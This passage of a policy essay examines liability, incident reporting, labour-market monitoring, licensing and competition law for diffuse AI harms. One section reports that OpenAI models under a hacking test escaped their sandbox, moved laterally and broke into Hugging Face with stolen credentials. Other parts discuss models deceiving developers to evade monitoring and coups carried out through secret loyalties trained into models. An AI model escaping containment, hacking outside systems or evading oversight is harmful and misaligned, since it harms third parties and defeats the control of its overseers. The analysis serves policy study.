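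New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta on behalf of the whole state. In March, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms. In August, a judge found that Meta had also created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. The judge compared the platforms to a factory whose pollution spreads, because the harm to children had become a burden on families, schools, hospitals and the police. Meta denied interfering with any public right comparable to clean air or water, and said the state had ignored the effects of other apps (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*).

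According to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), $420 million of the award against Meta is for treating the harm. The judge did not have to add up the losses of individual children. This case comes closer than the others to making a company pay for the condition of a society.

The rest of the order consists of conduct rules. For five years, Meta must limit how much teenagers in the state use Facebook and Instagram each month, restrict notifications, control adults' contact with minors more tightly, and stop its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with children. The judge refused to order changes to the recommendation algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay because he thought such orders could violate Meta's right to free speech and Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability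 for what their users post. The state therefore won money for a harm it blamed partly on addictive design, but could not make Meta remove some of the features it considered most addictive.

Meta has said it will appeal. Its 2025 profit was about $60 billion, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The two New Mexico judgments total $942 million, which is less than six days of that profit. The total could become much larger, because more than 40 states and 1,300 school districts have brought nuisance claims against social media companies.

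Weil says nobody would be entitled to sue if AI systems interfered in an election. The New Mexico ruling suggests that a state might try to sue by arguing that the public has a right to an undisturbed vote. The argument would be much harder to make for jobs or for dispersed economic power, because nobody has a general legal right to either.

### What current law covers

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people suing over careless conduct involving AI. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault still depend on each country's own law.

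The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them once the claimant shows they are likely.

The directive compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data not used for work. Its preamble says that purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't create liability by themselves. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program can therefore claim the wages she loses while she recovers, but a clerk replaced by a working program has no claim under the directive.

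Three American measures differ on whether to expand or limit liability for AI, but all concern harm that somebody can trace to a particular system. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective designs and inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, if the developers publish enough information about them. California has already passed AB 316, which stops companies from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

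### A safe harbour for certified developers

Ball would protect developers from some of these lawsuits. He compares AI with electricity and the telephone. If a criminal uses the phone system to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. Ball thinks a developer likewise can't reasonably pay for everything people do with a general form of intelligence. He also cites estimates that victims receive about half the money awarded in tort cases, compared with about 85% under the US scheme for vaccine injuries.

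Under his certification scheme, a developer that passed its private certifier's yearly audit would get a safe harbour from tort claims over misuse by customers. It would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model and for breaches of statutes such as civil rights laws. It would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. If the government revoked a certifier's licence, all the developers it had certified would lose protection at once, so careful companies would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. Legislators could also limit the safe harbour to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

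The safe harbour would make little difference to claims over diffuse harm, which mostly fail anyway. It would matter more for Weil's scheme. If a customer used a certified model in a small cyberattack, the victims could not sue the developer, so a court could not make the developer pay for the risk of a larger attack. The drug trial would probably still lead to a lawsuit, because the system deceived people without any customer misusing it.

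### What a court would need

To award damages for a society-wide effect, a court would need:

1. a legally protected public interest, and an official with the right to sue over it;
2. a wrongful act by the defendant;
3. evidence of how much of the effect came from acts of that kind;
4. a way to divide that part among the defendants;
5. a sum of money that corresponds to the harm.

Suppose a state requires companies whose software generates videos to label them as artificial, and lets its attorney general recover the public cost of any breach. Before an election, unlabelled videos spread false information about polling stations, and officials spend $20 million correcting it. If researchers can show that 60% of the confusion came from unlabelled AI videos, and that one company's software made half of those videos, the company would owe $20 million × 0.6 × 0.5 = $6 million. The court would be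 awarding the cost of correcting the false information, so it would not have to put a price on public trust.

For employment, even the second condition is not met. A legislature would have to outlaw some way of selling labour-saving software, and a court would then have to estimate the net number of jobs the unlawful sales had destroyed. A tax on developers would avoid both steps.

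## Whether incident reporting can detect gradual change

A lawsuit depends on a victim coming forward, whereas an incident reporting rule requires the company to tell the authorities that something went wrong, even if nobody has complained.

An incident reporting rule has five parts: the event that triggers a report, the person who must send it, the deadline, the authority that receives it, and how the report will be used. For example, if a hospital's software starts recommending ten times the right dose of a drug, the developer tells a regulator within days, and the regulator warns every other hospital with the same software. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) describes these reports as an early warning of harmful patterns.

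In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York passed their own rules later that year.

### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or injury results;
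- a catastrophic risk, as the state laws define it, turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these allows a report before any harm occurs. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt.

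New York uses the same definition. The EU's is different, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the AI Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined.

| | California | New York | EU, most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The four kinds above | The same four | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
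| Reporter | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Developer of the model |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU's voluntary Code makes "undue delay" more precise. A developer that follows it has two days to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A separate article of the AI Act sets deadlines of between two and 15 days for high-risk systems, such as some recruitment software, according to Jones Walker, another law firm.

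New York's deadline for reporting an incident could fall later than California's, even though New York allows three days and California allows 15. Pozza, Scott and White call New York's deadline a marked departure in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but the three days start only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* explains. If a developer notices something odd on day 1 and concludes on day 20 that it qualifies, New York's report is due on day 23. California's is due on day 16 if the developer "discovered" the incident when it noticed the oddity, and on day 35 if discovery means realising that the event met the definition.

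The reports can be very short. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. California keeps individual reports out of public records, but from 2027 it will publish anonymised totals every year.

The California Legislature wrote in the act's findings that incident reporting enables "monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence". That purpose covers far more than the four events on the act's list.

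### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to a network whose only route to the internet was a service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of the test answers. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly with stolen credentials.

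Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, but it did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack.

The EU's reporting system worked roughly as intended. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. A Commission official says in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had similar incidents, informed the Commission before going public and would send more information.

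On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received this set, so a connection with the break-in is plausible but unconfirmed.

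Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think that it did, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the case probably fell outside the rules, because the AI Act exempts testing done before a model goes on the market. His argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because OpenAI had already released it.

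California's law produced no report. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that only the law's deception category could have applied, because nobody died or was injured. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. It is also hard to show that a break-in with limited financial damage demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

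KQED gives another reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes deception only in a test designed to bring it out, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer cannot tell whether to report an incident until it knows whether its model was deceptive and dangerous, which the report is supposed to help the government find out. They would require developers to report unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

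Without a duty to report, outsiders learn what the company chooses to show them. OpenAI let researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, but Mission Local reports that it limited them to 18 days of activity and that they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

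Even the EU's regulator was not told about every incident. Independent researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library. OpenAI had not filed a report on this, and says it couldn't confirm the claim that its agents tried to exploit security flaws there.

Another investigation found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used a German website as a notice board, making 14,666 edits between May and July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), a story about that website, quotes a Commission spokesman confirming that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Euractiv reported eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the website case. Both accounts could be right if the spokesman meant the report on Hugging Face.

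### Counting incidents

Incident reports can reveal one kind of gradual change, a rise in the number of incidents. How soon they reveal it depends on how many reports there are.

Suppose a narrow definition produces two reports a year on average, and four arrive the next year. The underlying rate may have doubled, or it may just have been a bad year. If incidents occur independently, the chance of four or more at the old rate is

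1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6) ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven. If a wider definition produces 50 reports a year and the number rises to 100, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. This is another argument for the wider definition that Arnold and Llerena want.

The regulator would also need to know how many tasks AI agents were carrying out because, as in the loan example, the total can rise while the rate falls. The number of reports can also rise because developers have become more honest.

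Public databases can fill some of the gaps. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that classifies AI incidents, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) covers the break-in, although no American law required a report. Such a database can still only record events that somebody noticed.

### A change with no incident

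If 1,000 companies that each hire about ten beginners a year adopt AI, and each hires nine the next year, about 1,000 young people miss out on a job. No company has dismissed anyone, and the people who would have got those jobs don't know they would have been hired. The loss didn't happen on a particular day or at a place an inspector could visit.

The companies might not notice either. A count like this varies randomly by roughly its square root, so a company that averages ten hires will often hire seven or thirteen, and one fewer would not stand out. For all 1,000 companies together, the expected total is 10,000 and the random variation is only about 100. One fewer hire at each company would lower the total by 1,000, ten times the random variation, so a statistician with the combined figures would see it at once.

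The calculation assumes that companies' good and bad years are unrelated. But in a recession they all cut hiring together, so the total would fall even if AI had no effect. The combined figures are therefore much better evidence that hiring has fallen than of why it fell.

US law already requires a kind of incident report for job losses. Under the WARN Act, employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. A company that dismisses 500 people at one site has to file a notice, but one that stops hiring graduates doesn't, even if its workforce gradually shrinks by 500.

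The EU's wider definition of a serious incident would not help much in detecting gradual change. Recruitment software that illegally rejected women might cause a reportable breach of fundamental rights, but an employer that lawfully hires fewer people commits no such breach. Lund described this gap in EU rules for the National Board of Trade.

### Measuring young workers' jobs

The alternative is to measure the population directly, whether or not anyone reports an incident. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using monthly payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment in each age group from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

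The economists compared jobs more exposed to AI with less exposed jobs within the same company in the same month, because a simple comparison over time would have mixed up the effect of AI with everything else that happened in those years. If higher interest rates made a company cut both kinds of job, the comparison would cancel out most of that effect.

They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap for young workers at 19%. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they are not claiming that AI has reduced employment overall.

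A relative gap also differs from a count of lost jobs. If young people's jobs that are less exposed to AI grew from 100 to 110 while their more exposed jobs fell from 100 to 89, the gap would be 19%, though only 11 exposed jobs had been lost.

Remote work is a competing explanation. Jobs that AI can help with are mostly done at a computer, and so are jobs that people can do from home. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues. If managers find beginners harder to train remotely, they might hire fewer of them even without AI. Comparing jobs within a company doesn't remove this problem, because it may let its programmers work from home and keep its receptionists in the office.

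When the Stanford economists left out occupations that people can do remotely, the pattern largely remained. That is good evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation. But doing so also removed many of the jobs most exposed to AI, so the test provides weaker evidence about the workers who matter most.

A better test would compare the same occupation in different companies. If young programmers had lost as much ground in companies that stayed in the office as in companies that went remote, remote work could hardly be the cause. If the gap were 25% in remote companies and 5% in the others, remote work would explain much of it.

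Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates, which can be true alongside the Stanford result. Suppose 20 of every 100 graduates used to go into highly exposed jobs, and now only 16 do. If the other four find work in shops or schools, the graduate unemployment rate will not change. The rate also excludes graduates who gave up looking for work or stayed at university, because official unemployment counts only people who are looking for a job. Wu's finding is reassuring about whether graduates can find work, but much less so about whether they can start the careers they trained for.

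### Making companies report outcomes

Governments could also make companies report on the outcome itself. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained largely because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled for that reason. The department would publish the results.

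The figure for unfilled vacancies could capture the slow fall in hiring that layoff notices miss, but it is also the least reliable. A manager who hires nine people instead of ten may have had a smaller budget, fewer good applicants and a new AI system at the same time, and nobody can check a vacancy she never advertised.

Companies also have reasons to give misleading answers about why they cut jobs. An executive may tell investors that AI made staff unnecessary rather than admit that sales were poor, while one who fears a political backlash may blame the economy. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in 2025, and press reports about the first year found no employer that had named automation as a cause. AI may have caused no large layoffs in the state, or employers may have preferred not to disclose that it had.

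The Department of Labor could get more trustworthy data by asking employers for facts and leaving the explanation to researchers. Employers know how many people they hired, at what age and for which occupation, and the government can compare much of this with tax records. If employers also reported when they introduced AI in each department, researchers could check whether hiring then fell, and whether it fell more than in similar departments without AI.

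AI developers also have data on how people use their systems. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published an index of how people use Claude. It matches conversations to the tasks that make up occupations, and separates those in which the user hands over a task from those in which the user works on it with the model. Using this data, the Stanford economists found that employment among young workers had fallen mainly in occupations where people tended to hand tasks over.

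Usage data can show a change in how people work before it appears in employment figures, but it can't show what happens to the workers. An accountant who hands half her tasks to Claude may lose her job or take on twice as many clients. Anthropic also sees only its own customers, chooses how to categorize their usage, and can stop publishing the data at any time. If accountants moved to a rival's model, Anthropic's index would show accountants using less AI.

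An independent auditor could check a sample of the classifications and combine the figures from several developers. Some of this system exists in the EU, where developers are expected under the Code to monitor their most advanced models after release, using methods that include privacy-preserving data logging. But the purpose of this monitoring is to assess systemic risks, and the Code's list of those risks does not include employment.

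| Indicator | Who could check it | Decision it could trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents per million agent tasks | AI regulator, from developers' logs | Stricter rules for containing models during tests |
| Layoffs that employers attribute to AI | Labour department, but only the number and not the reason | A closer study of the industry |
| Hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds, by occupation | Statistics agency, from payroll records | Subsidies for employers that train beginners |
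| Share of tasks that users hand over to AI | Independent auditor, from several developers' data | A new list of exposed occupations |

### Before a regulator could act

A monitoring agency like the one Smuha proposes would need figures from before the change. The Stanford economists could compare employment before and after ChatGPT only because ADP had kept its records for other reasons. An agency that began collecting data in 2027 would have to rely on whatever older records it could find to learn how many beginners companies hired before they had AI.

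It would also need enough people in its data. If 80% of the young people in an occupation have a job, a survey that reaches 400 of them has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.039

In a smaller survey, sampling error would hide a real fall from 80% to 78%. With 10,000 people the margin of error is about 0.8 points, and the agency would probably detect the fall. Few surveys reach that many young people in a single occupation, which is why payroll records are useful. The agency would need a legal right to those records so that its access didn't depend on a private company's goodwill.

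Checking many occupations creates the opposite problem. If the agency tests 200 occupations every quarter and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get about ten false alarms a quarter. Waiting for the same warning two quarters in a row would cut that to about one every six months if the errors were unrelated, but the agency would then react to a real fall three months later.

Somebody would also have to set the response to a warning in advance, as the formula for the bank buffer is meant to do. For example, a legislature could require the labour ministry to act whenever the gap for young workers stayed above 15% for a year.

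How much proof the ministry needs should depend on the remedy. A subsidy for training beginners could start as soon as the gap crossed the threshold, because it would help young people whether AI or remote work was keeping them out. Before restricting how employers use AI, the ministry would need good evidence that AI was the cause. If the cause was remote work, the restriction would make companies less productive without getting beginners hired.

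## Whether licensing can steer the concentration of power

Lawsuits and incident reports both follow something that has already gone wrong, whereas a company needs a licence before it acts.

A bank, for example, needs a licence to take deposits. Before granting one, the supervisor checks that the bank has enough capital and competent managers. The bank must then meet conditions, such as holding its capital buffer and letting inspectors in, and the supervisor can revoke the licence if it doesn't. A rich company can pay a fine and carry on, but a bank that loses its licence has to stop taking deposits.

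Licensing also affects who takes part in an industry. A licensing authority can turn a developer away or close one down, while a court that awards damages has to deal with whichever developers exist. Licensing could therefore help keep power over AI dispersed, but it could also concentrate that power in very few hands.

### The 2023 proposal

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes an early and detailed case for licensing the most capable models. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. They treated licensing as the strictest of several ways to enforce safety standards, justified only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. They thought it could be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023.

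A government could require a licence before a developer trains an AI model or before it deploys one. A deployment licence would work like the approval of a new medicine, which a company can sell only after proper testing. Development licences are less common, but experimental aircraft in the US need a special certificate before anyone flies them, and laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs have to register and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues saw a case for a development licence because thieves can steal a model before its release and a developer may use a model internally without ever selling it.

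The results of safety tests would determine what a developer could do with a model. A model with no severe risks would need no special restrictions. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer might have to monitor the model closely for a period such as 12 months. If a model had both dangerous and safe uses, the developer might offer it only to customers whose identity it had checked. If the developer could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should not deploy the model.

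These conditions all concern the model or the developer's practices. A developer with 90% of the market would face the same tests as a newcomer, so the licence would not directly address its market share.

One suggested safety standard might incidentally hold back the leading developer. It would prevent large jumps in capability by limiting the computing power for a new model to some multiple of what the largest model known to be safe had used. If that model took 10²⁶ operations and the multiple was four, a developer rich enough to use 20 × 10²⁶ would have to stop at 4 × 10²⁶, the same limit as everyone else, which would give its rivals a better chance of keeping up.

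### How a licence can concentrate power

Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing could centralise power in the companies that held licences. Part of the reason is that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If the tests, audits and security that a licence requires cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.5% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 50% for one that earns $100 million. If the cost reduced an industry of ten equal developers to four equal ones, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, would rise from 1,000 to 2,500.

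They suggested subsidies for smaller developers, government support for wide access to low-risk systems, and powers to stop companies from abusing a dominant position. Those powers would have to come from competition law or something like it, because the safety tests would not provide them.

They also worried about abuse by governments. A minister who can revoke a licence can pressure the company that holds it, perhaps by hinting that renewal would be easier if its chatbot described the ruling party more favourably. If only three developers are licensed, the minister needs to pressure only three companies.

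The opposite danger is regulatory capture, in which the industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the regulator serves the industry. AI companies employ most of the people who understand the newest models, so an authority may depend on the companies for advice. Anderljung and colleagues proposed making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry, rotating staff between roles, and consulting a wide range of interest groups. Several contributors worked for companies that would have been among the first to apply for a licence. To their credit, they discuss these dangers openly, though they leave most of the solutions to later work.

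Lawmakers could make limits on concentration a condition of a licence, as they have in other industries. In 2004 the US Congress barred any one owner's television stations from reaching more than 39% of American households. But regulators counted only half the audience of some stations, so a company could comply while reaching far more than 39% of households.

A US banking law from 1994 generally stops a bank from buying a bank in another state if the combined company would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. A bank can still grow past 10% by attracting customers, as JPMorgan Chase did. The law also makes an exception for failing banks, which let JPMorgan buy First Republic in 2023 even though JPMorgan was already over the limit.

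Both limits give each company a figure it can check, so they avoid the main objection to society-wide targets. They worked less well at limiting concentration. Congress was willing to restrict growth through acquisitions but not growth through success in the market, and in an emergency the government accepted a larger bank to avoid a bank failure. An AI authority might face the same choice if a struggling developer with dangerous models needed a buyer.

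### Bills that resemble a licence

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would have licensed developers of advanced models. Their later, milder bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

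Unlike the three state laws on frontier AI, the bill names economic outcomes. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", which includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, also presents labour protections as one of the programme's main concerns. The bill's list of adverse incidents doesn't include concentration of political power, although an erosion of civil liberties might be a symptom of it.

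The definition is awkward because erosion is gradual, while incidents are usually sudden. The word "and" could also mean that a system has to damage all three things at once. Testers would have to estimate one system's effect on competition, which depends on what every other developer is selling.

These problems matter less than they might, because the bill doesn't require a model to pass the department's tests. Even if the tests suggested that a model would drive every rival out of business, the developer could release it the next day if the company had taken part and supplied what the department asked for. The bill requires developers to cooperate with an evaluation, so it uses the threat of a ban to gather information.

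The ban would also apply only when a developer gives outsiders access to a system. A developer would have to join the programme once it began training, but it could then use the finished model internally to speed up its research and pull further ahead.

Stronger measures could follow. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan with recommendations on licensing and an assessment of whether AI could threaten economic competition, including in labour markets. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, one of which is nationalisation. Nationalisation would transfer private power to the government, so it would not protect people from an abusive government.

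The legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026 is closer to a real licence. It would let an official block a model for posing unacceptable risks to society, and the official might count extreme concentration of power as one of those risks. But a developer could reasonably object that it had no way of knowing how much success would get its model blocked.

### Seizing power and growing into it

Power can become concentrated because someone seizes it or because someone keeps winning, and the law is in a very different position in each case.

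In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group take over a country. Past coups needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. They describe three ways AI could remove this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to later models it helped to build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

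Each of these plans requires someone to take an action that a law can describe in advance. Legislators could make it a crime to train a hidden loyalty into a model, and could require military AI to refuse illegal orders. A licence could add duties that an inspector can check, such as arranging outside audits for hidden loyalties, or keeping a record that others can read of all executive use of the most capable model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend measures like these, and also want several institutions to have access to the most powerful capabilities.

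Some developers already have their own rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. Such a rule could restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers used to provide. But Anthropic can change the rule, which covers only the company's mainline models. Outside audits matter because a plotter inside a developer would presumably use a model without the rule.

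Licensing offers much less protection if the plotter controls the licensing authority. A president who wanted a personally loyal model could threaten to revoke the licence of any developer that refused to build one. Courts that can overturn a revocation would help, as would a regulator whose head the president can't dismiss. Licensing also makes exclusive access more likely if it leaves only one or two developers at the frontier.

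Anthropic's constitution also illustrates why the gradual route is harder to block. Claude is supposed to judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate partly by the process used, and the document gives building better products and winning elections as examples of fair processes. This is sensible, since a model that refused to help companies compete would be useless for much ordinary business work. But a developer could grow from 20% of the market to 90% by building better products, with Claude's help at every step.

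One route can also lead to the other. A company that has lawfully become the only supplier of AI to the army, the police and the tax office could much more easily seize power, or help a president do so. Rules against coups would apply only at that last stage, when they might be hardest to enforce.

### What competition law can do about lawful success

Competition law exists to deal with powerful companies, so it should have the best chance of reaching the gradual route. But US law doesn't prohibit monopoly itself, and two recent cases against technology companies show how much the outcome depends on finding an unlawful act.

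In August 2024 a federal court held that Google had unlawfully monopolised general search and the text advertisements beside the results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, the court found that Google had monopoly power because of its dominant share and the barriers facing new competitors. The unlawful conduct was Google's use of distribution contracts that the court found exclusive in practice, even where they did not formally require exclusivity.

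According to the Department of Justice, Judge Amit Mehta's remedies decision in September 2025 barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It also required Google to share some of its search index and data on users' behaviour with rivals, and to offer them its search results. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or its Android operating system. PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* quotes his reason, that these were assets Google "did not use to effect any illegal restraints". The remedies were therefore based on Google's unlawful acts rather than its size.

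The order bars Google from using exclusive contracts to give Gemini, its AI assistant, the kind of advantage that its search engine had. DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025) says that the emergence of generative AI as a threat to Google's dominance played a key part in the decision. This is probably the closest an American court has come to steering the concentration of the AI market. Mehta could do it only because Google had already broken the law in search.

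Both sides have appealed. The government wants to reverse the part of the ruling that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the case want to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Otherwise, they argue, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). Google replies that competition on the merits never violates antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). If the appeal judges agree that Google simply had the better product, they will have no basis for any remedy, however large Google's market share.

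The two sides asked the court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026, according to *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* (Koenig, 2026). Meanwhile, the data-sharing isn't ready. In *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026), Koenig describes an October hearing at which Mehta complained about slow progress, nearly a year after his final orders. The government had sued in October 2020. If a case against an AI developer also took six years, the ruling would probably cover products no longer in use.

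A second case against Google, over advertising technology, is following a similar course. A judge in Virginia ordered the company to open up its system for placing advertisements but refused to break it up (Koenig, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*, 2026).

The FTC argued that Meta had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, but Judge James Boasberg ruled entirely against the agency in November 2025. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that the statute the FTC used allowed it to challenge only current or imminent violations, so it had to prove that Meta still had monopoly power.

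The result then depended on the boundary of the market. The FTC counted only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Boasberg's *Memorandum Opinion* finds that separating social networking from other social media might once have made sense but no longer does, so he included TikTok and YouTube. For example, if people spent 80 million hours a day on one company's apps and 20 million on those of its recognised rivals, the company's share would be 80%. If two video apps with another 150 million hours belonged in the same market, its share would be 32%.

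A court would have similar trouble with AI. A developer might have 70% of the market for coding assistants, 30% of the market for all chatbots, and 5% of the market for business software.

The FTC gave notice in January 2026 that it would appeal. If Boasberg was right about the market, the case is also evidence that lawful dominance can fade without regulators' help, since TikTok grew into a serious rival during the lawsuit. Mehta similarly saw generative AI as a possible threat to Google. People who expect dominant AI developers to lose their lead can cite both cases. But TikTok did not have to compete with a company that used its own product to improve that product. If automated research lets the leading AI developer improve faster than anyone else, the record of past technology companies may be a poor guide to whether its lead will last.

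Merger review lets authorities act before a company becomes dominant, but only if there is a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a rival AI developer, and paid to license its models, without buying the company. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that this counted as a merger and then cleared it.

British authorities can also investigate a whole market and order changes if its features harm competition, even when nobody has done anything wrong. In 2009 they concluded that competition suffered because one company, BAA, owned London's three largest airports and the main ones in Scotland. They ordered BAA, which had not broken any law, to sell Gatwick, Stansted and either Glasgow or Edinburgh. After several legal challenges, it completed the last sale in 2013.

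This is the best counterexample to the claim that law can't reach lawful concentration of power. A public body was responsible for making the market more competitive, and it turned that aim into an order that one named company could follow. It is harder to see what an AI developer would sell under such an order. An airport keeps working under a new owner, whereas a developer's position may rest on a few hundred researchers who can resign. An authority could require the developer to license its models to competitors, but that might spread dangerous capabilities along with the market power.

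### Licensing the regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), a legal scholar and a co-founder of Anthropic propose that governments should license private regulators and leave them to supervise the companies. The scheme works as follows:

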